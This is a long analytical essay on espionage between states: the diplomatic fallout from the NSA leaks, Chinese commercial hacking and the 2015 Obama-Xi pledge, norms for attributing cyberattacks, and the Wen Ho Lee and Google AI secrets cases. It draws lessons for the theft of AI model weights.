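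Germany took its strongest step on 10 July 2014, when it told the CIA's chief in Berlin to leave. The immediate cause was the discovery of two suspected American agents, one in the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, and the other in the defence ministry. According to DW's *Germany asks US agent to leave* (2014), investigators found 218 secret BND documents on the BND suspect's memory stick, including three about parliament's inquiry into the NSA. He was discovered because he had offered secrets to Russia. A Munich court later sentenced him to eight years in prison (Janjevic, *German triple agent sentenced to eight years*, 2016).

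The CIA officer had left by 17 July. Two days earlier, Obama and Merkel had spoken about improving intelligence cooperation, according to the White House (DW, *Top US spy leaves Germany*, 2014). In June 2015 prosecutors closed their investigation into Merkel's phone for lack of evidence that would stand up in court. Less than 20 months after Merkel's angry call to Obama, her spokesman said that Germany remained committed to working with the NSA and other American agencies because "they ensure our safety" (DW, *Prosecutors close Merkel phone tap probe*, 2015).

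### Brazil's postponed visit and its fighter jets

Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, had been moving closer to Washington when the leaks began. On 31 May 2013 Vice President Joe Biden visited her in Brasília and, according to her aides, nearly persuaded her to buy Boeing fighter jets in a deal worth more than $4 billion. On 1 September, Brazilian television reported that the NSA had spied on Rousseff's communications. Another report described spying on Petrobras, the state oil company she had once chaired. She asked Obama for an apology, and he offered a review of American intelligence-gathering.

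On 17 September the two governments postponed Rousseff's state visit, planned for 23 October, which would have been the first by a Brazilian leader in almost 20 years. The White House said in its *Statement by the Press Secretary on Postponement of the State Visit* (2013, The American Presidency Project) that regular talks on politics, economics, energy and defence would continue. A week later Rousseff told the UN General Assembly that such interception broke international law, a stronger claim than most international lawyers would accept. Brazil and Germany then sponsored a non-binding resolution on digital privacy, which the assembly adopted without a vote in December.

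On 18 December Rousseff gave the jet contract to Saab of Sweden. Brazilian officials told Reuters that the spying had decided the matter (*How US spying cost Boeing*, carried by the Deccan Herald). They may have been right, but they spoke anonymously, and their government had a reason to present the purchase as a punishment because it had received no apology for the spying. The defence minister said that Saab's jet also offered the best combination of price, maintenance costs and shared technology, and parts of the air force had preferred it all along. Boeing had been close to winning the sale and probably lost it because of the leaks, though it might have lost anyway.

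Rousseff went to Washington in June 2015, 21 months after the postponement. Asked about the spying, she told reporters that conditions had changed and said, "I believe President Obama", according to The American Presidency Project's transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Dilma Rousseff of Brazil* (2015). Two defence agreements that the countries had signed in 2010 had just taken effect. She never made the full state visit, because Brazil's Congress suspended her in May 2016 over an unrelated budget scandal. The choice of jets is the lasting consequence, since an air force usually depends on its fighter's maker for decades.

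### Cooperation that continued

The European Union and the United States began negotiating a large trade agreement in July 2013. Some European politicians wanted to suspend the talks over the spying, but Merkel rejected the idea within two days of the news about her phone, according to DW's *Europe seeks talks over NSA row* (2013). The talks continued until 2016 and failed mainly because of disputes over food standards, public contracts and special courts for investors, and then because of Donald Trump's election. The spying may have made the German public more suspicious of the agreement, but nobody has shown that it decided the outcome.

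France moved on quickly too. In October 2013, Le Monde reported that the NSA had collected data on about 70 million French phone calls in a month, and the French government protested. Days later, The Wall Street Journal reported that French intelligence services had collected the records outside France and passed them to the NSA. President François Hollande made a state visit to Washington the following February.

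Germany did interrupt intelligence sharing in one notable case, but its own conduct had caused much of the embarrassment behind the decision. In April 2015 German media reported that the BND had helped the NSA spy on French officials and the European Commission (DW, *New allegations against BND*, 2015). The next month the BND stopped passing on internet data from its listening station at Bad Aibling in Bavaria, because the Americans would not give a reason for each target. It had resumed by January 2016.

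The BND also spied on partners for Germany's own purposes. A parliamentary committee found that more than two-thirds of some 3,300 BND targets were diplomatic missions of EU and NATO states, according to DW's *BND found to have spied on EU, NATO* (2016). Until October 2013, the month Merkel complained to Obama, the targets also included a few foreign leaders, ministers and their staff. She told another inquiry that she had learned of the BND's practices only in 2015, and that her remark about friends had expressed a political belief. One member asked whether it was responsible to demand things of foreign services without knowing what Germany's own were doing, according to *Merkel testifies on NSA spying affair* (Chase, 2017).

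### The slower response of courts and customers

The leaders had largely made up by mid-2015, but a legal case arising from the leaks was still undecided. Since 2000, an arrangement called Safe Harbor had let American companies transfer Europeans' personal data to the United States if they certified that they met certain privacy standards. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data regulator in June 2013 that Facebook could not protect his data from the NSA. The regulator refused to investigate, Schrems went to court, and Irish judges referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

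On 6 October 2015 the court declared Safe Harbor invalid. It held that the European Commission had approved the arrangement without properly establishing that American law protected Europeans about as well as European law did. It also held that giving authorities general access to the content of communications violated the essence of the right to privacy, and that leaving people no legal way to see or correct their data violated the essence of the right to effective protection by the courts. More than 4,000 companies had relied on the arrangement. Most could keep transferring data under special contracts, but they faced years of uncertainty. The court struck down a replacement in July 2020, and a third arrangement began only in July 2023, ten years after Schrems first complained. Merkel could put good relations with Washington ahead of the dispute over her phone, but neither she nor Obama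 could settle the case once it was in court.

The commercial damage is harder to measure. In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington research group with funding from technology companies, estimated that American cloud-computing firms would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion over three years. James Staten, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thought losses across the industry might reach $180 billion by 2016. Newspapers widely quoted both figures.

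Both figures were estimates, not counts of lost sales. The foundation assumed that American firms would lose 10% or 20% of the foreign market, relying partly on a survey of about 200 people outside the United States, 10% of whom said they had cancelled a project with an American provider. Staten's larger figure also included business that non-American providers might lose. In 2015 another Forrester analyst reduced the estimate to $47 billion. Amazon's cloud revenue roughly quadrupled between 2013 and 2016, which makes a collapse in trust hard to believe, though revenue might have grown faster without the leaks. Individual cases are better evidence. In June 2014, for example, the German government said it would end a contract with the American telecoms company Verizon, citing the surveillance.

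### China's reply to American complaints

Obama was due to meet Xi Jinping in California on 7 and 8 June 2013, and planned to press him about Chinese hackers who stole from American companies. The first Snowden article came out two days before the meeting. On 7 June The Guardian published a secret order in which Obama had told officials to list foreign targets for possible American cyberattacks. Obama raised the thefts anyway, but within a week Snowden had told a Hong Kong newspaper about American hacking of Chinese targets.

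The political scientists Henry Farrell and Martha Finnemore described the effect in a Foreign Affairs essay, which Farrell (2013) posted as *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)*. Chinese officials had known about American hacking but avoided raising it directly, to protect the relationship. After the leaks, staying silent would have made them look weak. A Chinese defence ministry spokesman said the affair had revealed the "true face" of the United States.

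American officials replied that all states spy for security, whereas China stole commercial secrets to help its companies. The disclosures about Petrobras made that distinction harder to defend, as did reports in March 2014 that the NSA had broken into the servers of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, and copied source code. The Americans said they did not pass such material to their own companies. That may well be true, but the NSA still had Huawei's code, and Huawei had no way to check whether it had been shared.

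The leaks gave China a ready answer to American complaints about hacking. They probably delayed the American campaign by some months and lost it some sympathy abroad. Farrell and Finnemore wrote in late 2013 that Washington had been forced to stop publicly shaming China over hacking, but the pause was shorter than they expected. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with stealing from American companies, and in 2015 Xi accepted, at least in words, the distinction between commercial theft and other spying.

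### Does hypocrisy matter?

The essay argues more broadly that leaks hurt even when they reveal little that experts did not suspect. In its account, American power depends partly on other countries regarding it as legitimate, so American leaders profess principles that they cannot always follow. Allies benefit from the arrangement and usually pretend not to notice. Official documents make that pretence impossible, so allies have to object, and rivals can use the documents to excuse their own behaviour.

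Michael Cohen of the Century Foundation disagreed, in an exchange that Farrell reprinted in *More on US hypocrisy* (2014). Cohen doubted that the leaks showed much hypocrisy, since the NSA's own website says that it collects foreign communications. More importantly, he saw no reason why allies would harm themselves to punish hypocrisy. He argued that Germany would not leave NATO over a tapped phone, just as Europeans had not abandoned the alliance over Iraq or the torture of prisoners. Cohen cited Robert Gates, who as defense secretary had played down an earlier leak by arguing that other countries work with Washington out of self-interest, whether or not they like or trust it.

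Farrell and Finnemore replied that they did not think foreign leaders were sincerely outraged. Rousseff would probably have preferred to ignore the spying, but the public would not let her. In a comment under the exchange, Farrell wrote that leaders would want to return to normal, but voters in at least some countries would stop them.

Cohen was right about the leaders. Even in Brazil, the essay's best example, Rousseff dropped a proposal to make internet companies store data inside the country before she signed a new internet law in April 2014. Farrell and Finnemore were right to expect a major dispute over European data, but judges had more to do with it than voters did. The economist John Quiggin also objected to the claim that everyone already knew. He wrote that the surveillance went at least as far as informed people had expected, and that many experts had assumed it had stricter limits.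 People who expect spying can therefore still be shocked by its scale.

### Allies with AI projects

A government that accuses another of stealing AI should expect the same reply China gave in 2013. The NSA was one of three agencies behind the American advisory of September 2026 that named Chinese AI companies, and its own spying on Huawei makes it an awkward accuser. Washington could answer that it takes foreign technology only for security. But an agency that copied a foreign company's weights to check them for military uses would hold exactly what a competitor wanted, and no outsider could confirm that it hadn't shared them.

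Farrell and Finnemore thought a government caught breaking its own principles could either drop them or live up to them. If Washington admitted that it steals AI models too, it would have little basis for asking others to stop. If it stopped stealing them, it would know less about Chinese systems that it has good reason to worry about.

Allies are also likely targets. France has Mistral, which develops its own models, and the Netherlands has ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. An American agency might want to know what they are selling to China, or whether they are about to catch up with an American company. Allies also have reasons to spy on American laboratories. If a company withholds its best model, a friendly government that cannot test it has some of the motive to steal it that Lohn described for China.

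The discovery that an ally had stolen AI model weights or research secrets could do more damage than the tapping of Merkel's phone, because the victim would have lost something of commercial value. Relations between the two governments might still change little. Rousseff could turn down Boeing because Saab had a good jet to sell her, but an ally that relies on American chips and models may have no other supplier.

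## Chinese theft of company secrets by hacking, 2013 to 2021

American officials had known for years that intruders in China were copying designs, prices and emails from American companies. In 2013 they adopted a policy of exposing the theft publicly. Over the next few years they endorsed a private company's published evidence, charged Chinese officers and threatened sanctions. In September 2015 Xi Jinping promised that his government would not steal trade secrets to help Chinese companies. Break-ins fell for a while, though people still disagree about why, and by 2018 the United States was accusing China of breaking the promise.

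### Naming a military unit

Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) was the first detailed public accusation. Mandiant, an American firm that investigates computer break-ins, traced the theft of hundreds of terabytes of data from at least 141 organizations to one group of hackers, which it identified as Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. The hackers stayed in a victim's network for 356 days on average, and in one case for almost five years.

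The evidence was circumstantial but extensive. Over two years, Mandiant watched the hackers log in to their own attack servers 1,905 times, and in 97% of those sessions the keyboard was set for simplified Chinese. Almost all the connections came from Shanghai, where the unit had a 12-storey building. Mandiant conceded that a different secret organization might be doing the same work close to the unit's building, but thought it unlikely.

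Mandiant released more than 3,000 technical clues that other companies could use to spot the group, though it expected the hackers to respond by changing their methods and becoming harder to follow. China's Defence Ministry replied that the report lacked technical proof (Gallo and Beattie, 2013, *Chinese Army Rejects US Report on Cyber Hacking*). But because Mandiant had used no classified information, American politicians could endorse its findings without revealing what their own agencies knew. Senator Dianne Feinstein called the findings "essentially correct". The unit went quiet, but about three months later Mandiant found it working again at 60% to 70% of its earlier level.

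On 19 May 2014 the Justice Department charged five of the unit's officers, the first such charges against another state's hackers. The department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* lists six victims, all in nuclear power, metals or solar energy. One officer allegedly stole pipe designs from Westinghouse while it was building four reactors in China and negotiating with a state-owned company there. Another allegedly took SolarWorld's costs and its lawyers' advice during a trade dispute with Chinese manufacturers. Prosecutors also said that a state-owned company had hired the unit to build a secret database about the steel industry. This allegation connected the hackers to a business that could profit from their work, which is usually the hardest part to prove.

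China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs immediately called the charges fabricated, accused the United States of large-scale hacking and suspended the two countries' cyber working group (*China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel*, 2014). This closed the forum meant for discussing such complaints, but the two countries kept cooperating on other issues. That November, Barack Obama and Xi jointly announced climate targets in Beijing, and the American and Chinese militaries signed two agreements on avoiding accidents.

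China may have retaliated more harshly against Canada. In the summer of 2014 Canadian police, at the request of the United States, arrested Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who had helped hackers steal data on American military aircraft. Weeks later China detained Kevin and Julia Garratt, a Canadian couple who ran a café near the North Korean border, and accused them of spying. China did not admit that the cases were connected, but many Canadians assumed they were. Su pleaded guilty in March 2016, and Kevin Garratt went home that September.

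### The promise of September 2015

In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing the Treasury to freeze the assets of foreign hackers and of companies that benefited from stolen trade secrets. In late August, less than a month before Xi was due in Washington for a state visit, newspapers reported that officials were preparing to use the order against Chinese firms. Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's head of security, who held talks in Washington from 9 to 12 September, according to the White House's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (2015).

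Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, told PBS that the threat of sanctions got China to negotiate. James Lewis, a Washington cyber expert, thought the charges had helped too. China had suspended talks in response to the charges but sent an envoy when threatened with sanctions, which favours Alperovitch's view. But sanctions require named targets and evidence, and the charges had shown that the Americans could produce both. The approaching visit also gave Xi a reason to settle quickly.

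On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". The full text, in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), limits this to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, set up a hotline and hold ministerial talks twice a year. A less well-known passage in the list says that states should not misappropriate trade secrets for their companies' benefit. It does not mention hacking, so it would also cover secrets obtained by bribing an engineer.

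The agreement was not legally binding. But *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015), a briefing for Congress, said China appeared to have accepted for the first time that stealing secrets to help companies was different from spying for national security. It also noted doubts about whether the PLA shared Xi's intentions.

Because Obama did not ask Xi to admit anything, Xi could promise not to steal while still denying that China ever had. Khrushchev, by contrast, had told Eisenhower to condemn the U-2 flights. According to the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Xi asked that nobody "politicize this issue", and Obama kept the sanctions in reserve, saying that the question now was whether actions would follow words. Britain soon obtained a similar promise, according to the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian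 research institute, and in November the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed the principle.

### Spying for security and stealing for companies

The promise did not cover the theft of government files, which American officials discussed with unusual frankness. In June 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had copied files from the Office of Personnel Management, its human resources agency. The files covered about 22 million people and included background checks on people with access to secrets, detailing their debts, relatives and foreign contacts. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect and said "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did", according to Federal News Network's *U.S. intelligence chief calls China 'leading suspect' in OPM breach*.

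Michael Hayden, who had run both the NSA and the CIA, went further, saying that he would have taken the equivalent Chinese files without asking anyone's permission and that the shame belonged to the Americans who had failed to protect their own files, as Wittes (2015) reported in *Michael Hayden*. In September Clapper warned Congress against criticizing others for spying that the United States also does. He called the breach "a passive intelligence collection activity just like we do", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Intel chiefs draw distinction between digital espionage and malicious hacks*.

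The United States charged Chinese officers over the theft of pipe drawings and emails about steel, but charged nobody over a theft that could expose its spies for decades. In this period the American reaction depended more on who would benefit from the stolen material than on how much harm the loss did.

The rule against commercial espionage arguably suits the United States better than China, because the United States has very capable spies and many trade secrets. Xi's idea of national security includes the economy, and a Chinese law of July 2015 made economic security part of the state's duties. Goldsmith and Williams (2017) argued in *The Chinese Hacking Indictments and the Frail "Norm" Against Commercial Espionage* that almost any objective could count as security under this definition, and they doubted that the two governments had ever agreed on what they were promising.

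The Americans did not always keep to this distinction either. Su's case concerned data on the C-17 transport and the F-22 and F-35 fighters, and any intelligence service would consider an enemy's fighter a proper target. Prosecutors stressed that Su hoped to make money from the data, but a senior official later said that Su's partners belonged to the Chinese air force.

### How far the theft fell

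The best public evidence comes from FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), which reviewed 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. It found 262 break-ins to victims' networks by these groups from early 2013 to May 2016, 182 of them in the United States. Active break-ins fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) reported this as a 90% drop and quoted security executives who thought China was keeping its word.

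The blog emptywheel pointed out that victims often find a break-in long after it began, so the total for a recent month will rise as they call in investigators. Given Mandiant's average delay of 356 days, the figure for May 2016 is probably much too low. The delay does not explain the decline in 2014, because FireEye had about two years to discover those cases.

FireEye's finances also suggest that the fall in Chinese hacking was real, and the company had little reason to invent a decline because it sells protection against hacking. In the summer of 2016 it cut jobs and lowered its revenue forecast for the year from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, partly because its investigations had become smaller and shorter, according to IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*.

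Theft did not stop. CrowdStrike said in October 2015 that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the agreement. According to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016), FireEye counted 13 Chinese groups that got into company networks in the United States, Europe or Japan between September 2015 and June 2016, and one of its analysts recalled tracking 60 to 70 groups in 2013. Some of the later targets were hard to classify. One group collected files about navigation software, which is useful to both airlines and missile designers, and FireEye said it could not tell whether the spying was commercial or military without knowing who received the data.

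The decline began more than a year before the agreement, so the promise cannot have caused most of it. The timing of the May 2014 charges fits the decline much better. Lewis said the charges had "an amazing effect in China, more than we could have hoped for".

Two of Xi's own reforms also fit the timing of the decline. He launched an anti-corruption campaign in 2013, which threatened officers who used military hackers to earn money on the side, and took personal charge of internet policy in February 2014. His biggest change, a new branch of the armed forces that included the military's hackers, came at the end of 2015, about 18 months after the decline began, so it may have helped to keep the numbers down but did not start the decline.

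*The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (Goldsmith and Williams, 2018) favors two explanations, the crackdown on freelance theft and better concealment. Concealment is hard to rule out because successful hiding would produce the same data that FireEye saw. The later charges give it some support, since most concerned the Ministry of State Security and its contractors, who are generally considered more careful than the PLA. China may have moved much of the work from the PLA to them. FireEye also saw no coordinated change in how the groups behaved, which is odd if they were all obeying one order from the top.

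The promise probably confirmed a reduction that Xi already wanted for his own reasons. He gave up little by making it in 2015, and it may have made the reduction last longer.

### The promise breaks down

In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security firm with ties to the Ministry of State Security, with stealing from Siemens, Moody's Analytics and Trimble, a maker of satellite navigation equipment. Some of the alleged theft took place as late as May 2017. The Americans had first asked Beijing for help, as the 2015 agreement provided, but received "no meaningful response".

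In March 2018 the US Trade Representative reported that hacking in support of Chinese industrial policy was continuing, and the Trump administration used the report to justify tariffs. US prosecutors brought more charges that autumn. In December they accused two men of working with China's Ministry of State Security in a 12-year campaign against companies in at least 12 countries, as well as NASA and the US Navy, according to Courthouse News (2018). Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan criticized China at the same time.

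The US government had considered imposing financial sanctions alongside the December charges, but Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin reportedly blocked them because he feared they would derail trade talks. The talks continued despite the charges, and in January 2020 the two countries signed a trade deal in which China agreed to treat electronic intrusion as a form of trade secret theft under its own law.

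The American distinction between espionage and commercial theft was also becoming less clear. In February 2020 prosecutors charged four PLA members with stealing the personal data of about 145 million Americans from Equifax, a credit-reporting company. Spies could use that data in much the same way as the personnel records. Attorney General William Barr said that the United States did not normally charge foreign officers for intelligence work, but made an exception for the indiscriminate theft of civilians' data.

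The accusation of July 2021 was about recklessness as much as theft. Early that year, hackers used undisclosed flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email system, to break into the servers of a limited number of targets. Shortly before Microsoft released a fix in March, they and other hackers began breaking into every vulnerable server they could find, leaving backdoors that criminals could also use. Britain estimated that more than 250,000 servers were affected.

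On 19 July the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, the European Union and NATO issued statements, and American prosecutors unsealed charges against four people over a separate hacking campaign. The United States did not sanction China. Three months earlier it had sanctioned Russia, partly for the SolarWinds operation, in which Russian spies used a corrupted software update to read government email. SolarWinds was more acceptable under the rule Clapper and Hayden had described, but it drew the heavier penalty. China depended less on American goodwill than Russia did on American finance, and American companies had far more to lose in China. Joe Biden and Xi held a video summit that November.

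### What an accuser has to prove

Governments have agreed on very little about how to accuse one another. In July 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, wrote that accusations that a state has committed wrongful acts "should be substantiated". The group added that tracing an operation to a country's territory or equipment may not be enough to show that its government was responsible. Obama and Xi welcomed the report in their agreement. In 2021 a larger group repeated both points and advised states to consider the technical evidence, the wider context and the effects of an incident, and to consult the other state, before reaching a conclusion.

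These norms are voluntary, and they don't specify to whom an accusation must be substantiated. The United States, Britain and France have each said that international law does not require them to publish their evidence. Publishing it might expose a source. China says that an accuser needs complete and sufficient evidence and that linking an attack to a government is a highly sensitive political matter. After the July 2021 statements, its foreign ministry said that Washington had ganged up with allies to smear China for political reasons.

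China is partly right that joint accusations are political, since governments choose when to accuse and whom to invite. The countries that join are nearly always American allies. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intercepted communications with the United States, usually sign, often along with Japan and some European states. Large neutral countries such as India and Brazil usually stay out. That does not make the accusations false. Some of the joining states have their own evidence, and a statement that several intelligence services have checked is harder to dismiss as one government's invention.

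Larger groups tend to use weaker language. In July 2021 Britain directly blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state. The EU, whose 27 members had to agree on the text, referred to activity "from the territory of China" and urged Beijing to act against it. NATO only acknowledged that some of its members had blamed China. But in August 2025 agencies from 13 countries, including Germany, Italy and Spain, put their names to a more specific document, which named three Chinese companies that had allegedly helped the state's hackers get into telephone networks. The American advisory on AI firms a year later had a very similar format.

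Gathering evidence that would satisfy a court can take much longer than publicly blaming a state. In July 2025, four years after the governments blamed China for the Exchange intrusions, Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, a Chinese citizen, at a Milan airport. American prosecutors accused him of taking part in the intrusions for China's Ministry of State Security.

### China accuses the NSA

China used to answer American charges with denials and general complaints about American hacking, but since 2022 it has published detailed accusations of its own. In September 2022 its virus response centre and the security company 360 accused the NSA of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research. The investigators said the intruders kept American office hours, took American holidays off and used English-language systems, which is similar to the evidence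 Mandiant had used.

In 2024 the virus centre published three reports claiming that American agencies had invented Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for the Chinese hackers found inside American power and water systems. That December another Chinese agency accused American intelligence of stealing trade secrets from two technology companies, which Obama had said the United States did not do. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three alleged NSA employees and offered rewards for them over cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games. In October the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time.

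The NSA rarely comments on such claims, and outsiders cannot check most of them. The claim about the university is believable, because an American intelligence service would be expected to target a military research centre. Several governments and companies independently found the Volt Typhoon intruders, so China's claim about that group is not believable.

FCW's *DOJ official says 'name and shame' is one piece of the puzzle* (2019) mentions the fear among critics of the American policy that charging foreign officers would invite other states to expose American ones. The notice from Harbin exposed American officers six years later.

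### Whether accusations change behaviour

The Carnegie Endowment (2019) describes two views of criminal charges against Chinese hackers. Sceptics, led by Goldsmith and Williams, argue that an officer in Shanghai loses little by being unable to visit the United States, while China gains billions of dollars from the theft. They also think that accusing hackers without punishing them does harm, because it shows every other government that the United States can detect thieves but not stop them. John Carlin, who oversaw the early charges at the Justice Department, holds the other view and regards charges as one part of a package that also includes sanctions and diplomacy.

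*Persistent Enforcement* (2020), an article in a national security law journal, counts 23 sets of charges after the first, against people from China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Syria. Their effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe how much these countries would have stolen without them, and the government may have taken secret action at the same time. Williams, writing for Brookings in 2020, saw no meaningful reduction in Chinese theft.

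FireEye's case histories give more detail about individual hacking groups. One replaced many of its tools after a report exposed them in late 2014. Another stopped attacking organizations in the United States but continued to attack those in Taiwan, India and Japan. A third kept attacking chemical companies for two years without changing anything. These cases, and Unit 61398's return after three months, suggest that exposed groups usually lose some time and some tools.

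Changing a government's policy seems to take more than accusations. China made its one clear concession in 2015, after the United States had named individuals and threatened Chinese companies with a specific penalty, and when Xi had a summit he wanted to protect. The accusations of 2018 and 2021 came without a comparable threat, and China made no comparable promise in response. It is hard to generalize from one success, particularly as Xi may have wanted to rein in his hackers anyway.

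### Applying the line to AI

The 2015 promise is hard to apply to a frontier AI model because the promise depends on what the thief intends to do with the material, and the same weights can be used to write advertisements, find flaws in an enemy's software and sort intercepted phone calls. Lohn testified that stealing AI would both help China's industry and undermine American companies' markets and influence. If the Ministry of State Security copied Mythos to find out what it could do to Chinese networks, that would be spying for security. It would be acceptable under Hayden's test, because an American intelligence director who could get the weights of a Chinese military model would surely take them.

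If the ministry then lent the file to a Chinese AI company, even just for help with testing, the theft would become commercial, and the victim could not see that happen. Investigators could at least ask why an army would want stolen pipe designs.

The prosecutors in the Boyusec case stressed that the navigation technology stolen from Trimble "had no military applications". Prosecutors could not say that about a frontier AI model. The companies that build these models also sell to the Pentagon, so they look more like Lockheed, a defense contractor, than like SolarWorld, a commercial solar manufacturer.

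An agreement between two governments not to copy each other's model weights for any purpose would be easier to apply than a rule about intent, because any copy discovered would be a violation, whoever was using it. But each government would be giving up a kind of spying that it now considers legitimate, against targets that it increasingly regards as military. The United States gave up much less with the 2015 promise, since it said it had never done the kind of spying that the promise ruled out.

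## Two spy cases that shrank in court: Los Alamos and Google

In two prominent cases, American prosecutors accused a man of taking secrets for a foreign power, with China as the obvious suspect. Both times they proved that he had copied the files but not that he had done it for a foreign state. Wen Ho Lee, a nuclear weapons scientist, pleaded guilty in 2000 to one of the 59 charges against him. In August 2026, a judge acquitted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of economic espionage, seven months after a jury had convicted him. In both cases, the effects on relations with China had little to do with the result in court.

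### The W-88 and Wen Ho Lee

In 1995 a Chinese man gave the CIA a Chinese document, dated 1988, that contained secret details of several American warheads. One was the W-88, a compact hydrogen bomb for submarine-launched missiles. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent him. It is still unclear why China would have given the United States evidence of its own spying.

Energy Department officials assumed that the details had leaked from Los Alamos, the department's weapons laboratory that had designed the W-88. They soon focused on Lee, a US citizen from Taiwan who worked on computer codes that simulate nuclear explosions and had visited Beijing in the 1980s. Robert Vrooman, the laboratory's former head of counterintelligence, pointed out that a description of the warhead had gone to 548 addresses across the government and its contractors. He thought investigators had singled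 out Lee largely for being ethnically Chinese. A Justice Department review later found that the Energy Department had misled the FBI into thinking that few people could have been the source.

The New York Times first reported the story on 6 March 1999. The next day an FBI agent seeking a confession reminded Lee that the Rosenbergs had been electrocuted, and a day later the laboratory fired Lee. In May a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox, a California Republican, published a declassified version of its report on Chinese acquisition of American technology. The Cox Report stated that China had stolen design information on seven American warheads, and that this put its knowledge of hydrogen bombs "on a par with our own".

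The intelligence agencies had been more careful in April. They concluded that China had obtained classified information by espionage and that this had "probably accelerated" its weapons programme. But they did not know whether China had any blueprints, and they could not separate what the spies had contributed from published research, press leaks, contacts between scientists and China's own work. In July China issued a rebuttal saying that much of the supposedly stolen information was on the internet. In December a group of specialists judged, in an assessment published by Stanford University, that the Cox Report had some important facts wrong and had drawn unwarranted conclusions.

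Lee had copied a large collection of weapons codes onto an unsecured network and then onto portable tapes, several of which were missing. This was seriously wrong, but it was not what investigators had first suspected. The indictment of December 1999 did not accuse him of giving anything to China. The most serious charges carried a possible life sentence and required prosecutors to prove that he meant to harm the United States or help a foreign country. They eventually named eight places he might have meant to help, including Switzerland and Australia, on the theory that he was looking for a job.

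Lee spent nine months in solitary confinement. Then an FBI agent admitted giving inaccurate testimony about Lee's conduct, and a veteran weapons designer testified that nearly all the information in the codes was already public. In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to improperly keeping national defence information, and Judge James Parker sentenced him to time served. Parker apologized "for the unfair manner you were held in custody by the executive branch". Prosecutors have never charged anyone with giving China the W-88 design.

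### The exchanges that ended

In the mid-1990s Los Alamos and the two other American weapons laboratories, Livermore and Sandia, began technical exchanges with their Chinese counterparts, mainly on how to guard nuclear material and track it closely enough that nobody could steal enough for a bomb unnoticed. In July 1998 the two sides demonstrated a working system at a nuclear research institute in Beijing. The exchanges stopped amid the spying allegations, and the laboratories have never resumed them on that scale. Congress also passed a law in 1999 restricting Chinese visits to the laboratories and contacts between the two countries' armed forces.

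Hui Zhang of Harvard University, who studies Chinese nuclear security, has called this a serious loss, because the exchanges had begun to introduce Chinese specialists to modern methods of protecting and measuring nuclear material. The two governments later cooperated on civilian nuclear security, and a joint training centre opened in Beijing in 2016. But that work did not cover the military programme, which holds most of China's material that could be used in a bomb.

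The United States also lost a source of information about Chinese weapons work. Danny Stillman, who ran intelligence at Los Alamos, toured Chinese nuclear weapons sites several times in the 1990s and learned a great deal. He later used what he learned in *The Nuclear Express* (2009), a history he wrote with Thomas Reed, who was the source of the pipeline explosion story.

Congress had some reason to be nervous about visits. In 1997 Peter Lee, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and Livermore and was not related to Wen Ho Lee, admitted telling Chinese scientists classified information during a trip to China in 1985. His case was a good argument for supervising scientists who knew how bombs worked, but a weaker one for ending talks about locks, sensors and inventories.

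A bombing also strained relations that spring. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States called it a mistake, and China suspended military contacts and arms control talks. The contacts later resumed, and in November the two countries agreed terms for China to join the World Trade Organization. The spy scandal's lasting damage was therefore narrow, as it had been for Britain after Fuchs, but it harmed work that made the United States and China safer.

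Something similar could easily happen with AI. The people best placed to discuss how to secure or control a dangerous model tend to work for the companies and agencies that hold the secrets. After a theft, their contacts would be among the first a legislature wanted to stop.

### A start-up and Google's files

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the data centres where it trains AI models. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, he pasted text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. According to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, a Google security manager told the jury that this removed the information identifying Google as the author. Between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023 Ding transferred 1,255 documents,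 or about 14,000 pages, but the trial focused on just over 100 of the documents.

The files contained research secrets and no model weights. They described Google's own chips and the software that links thousands of chips into one supercomputer. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and to reduce its dependence on Nvidia.

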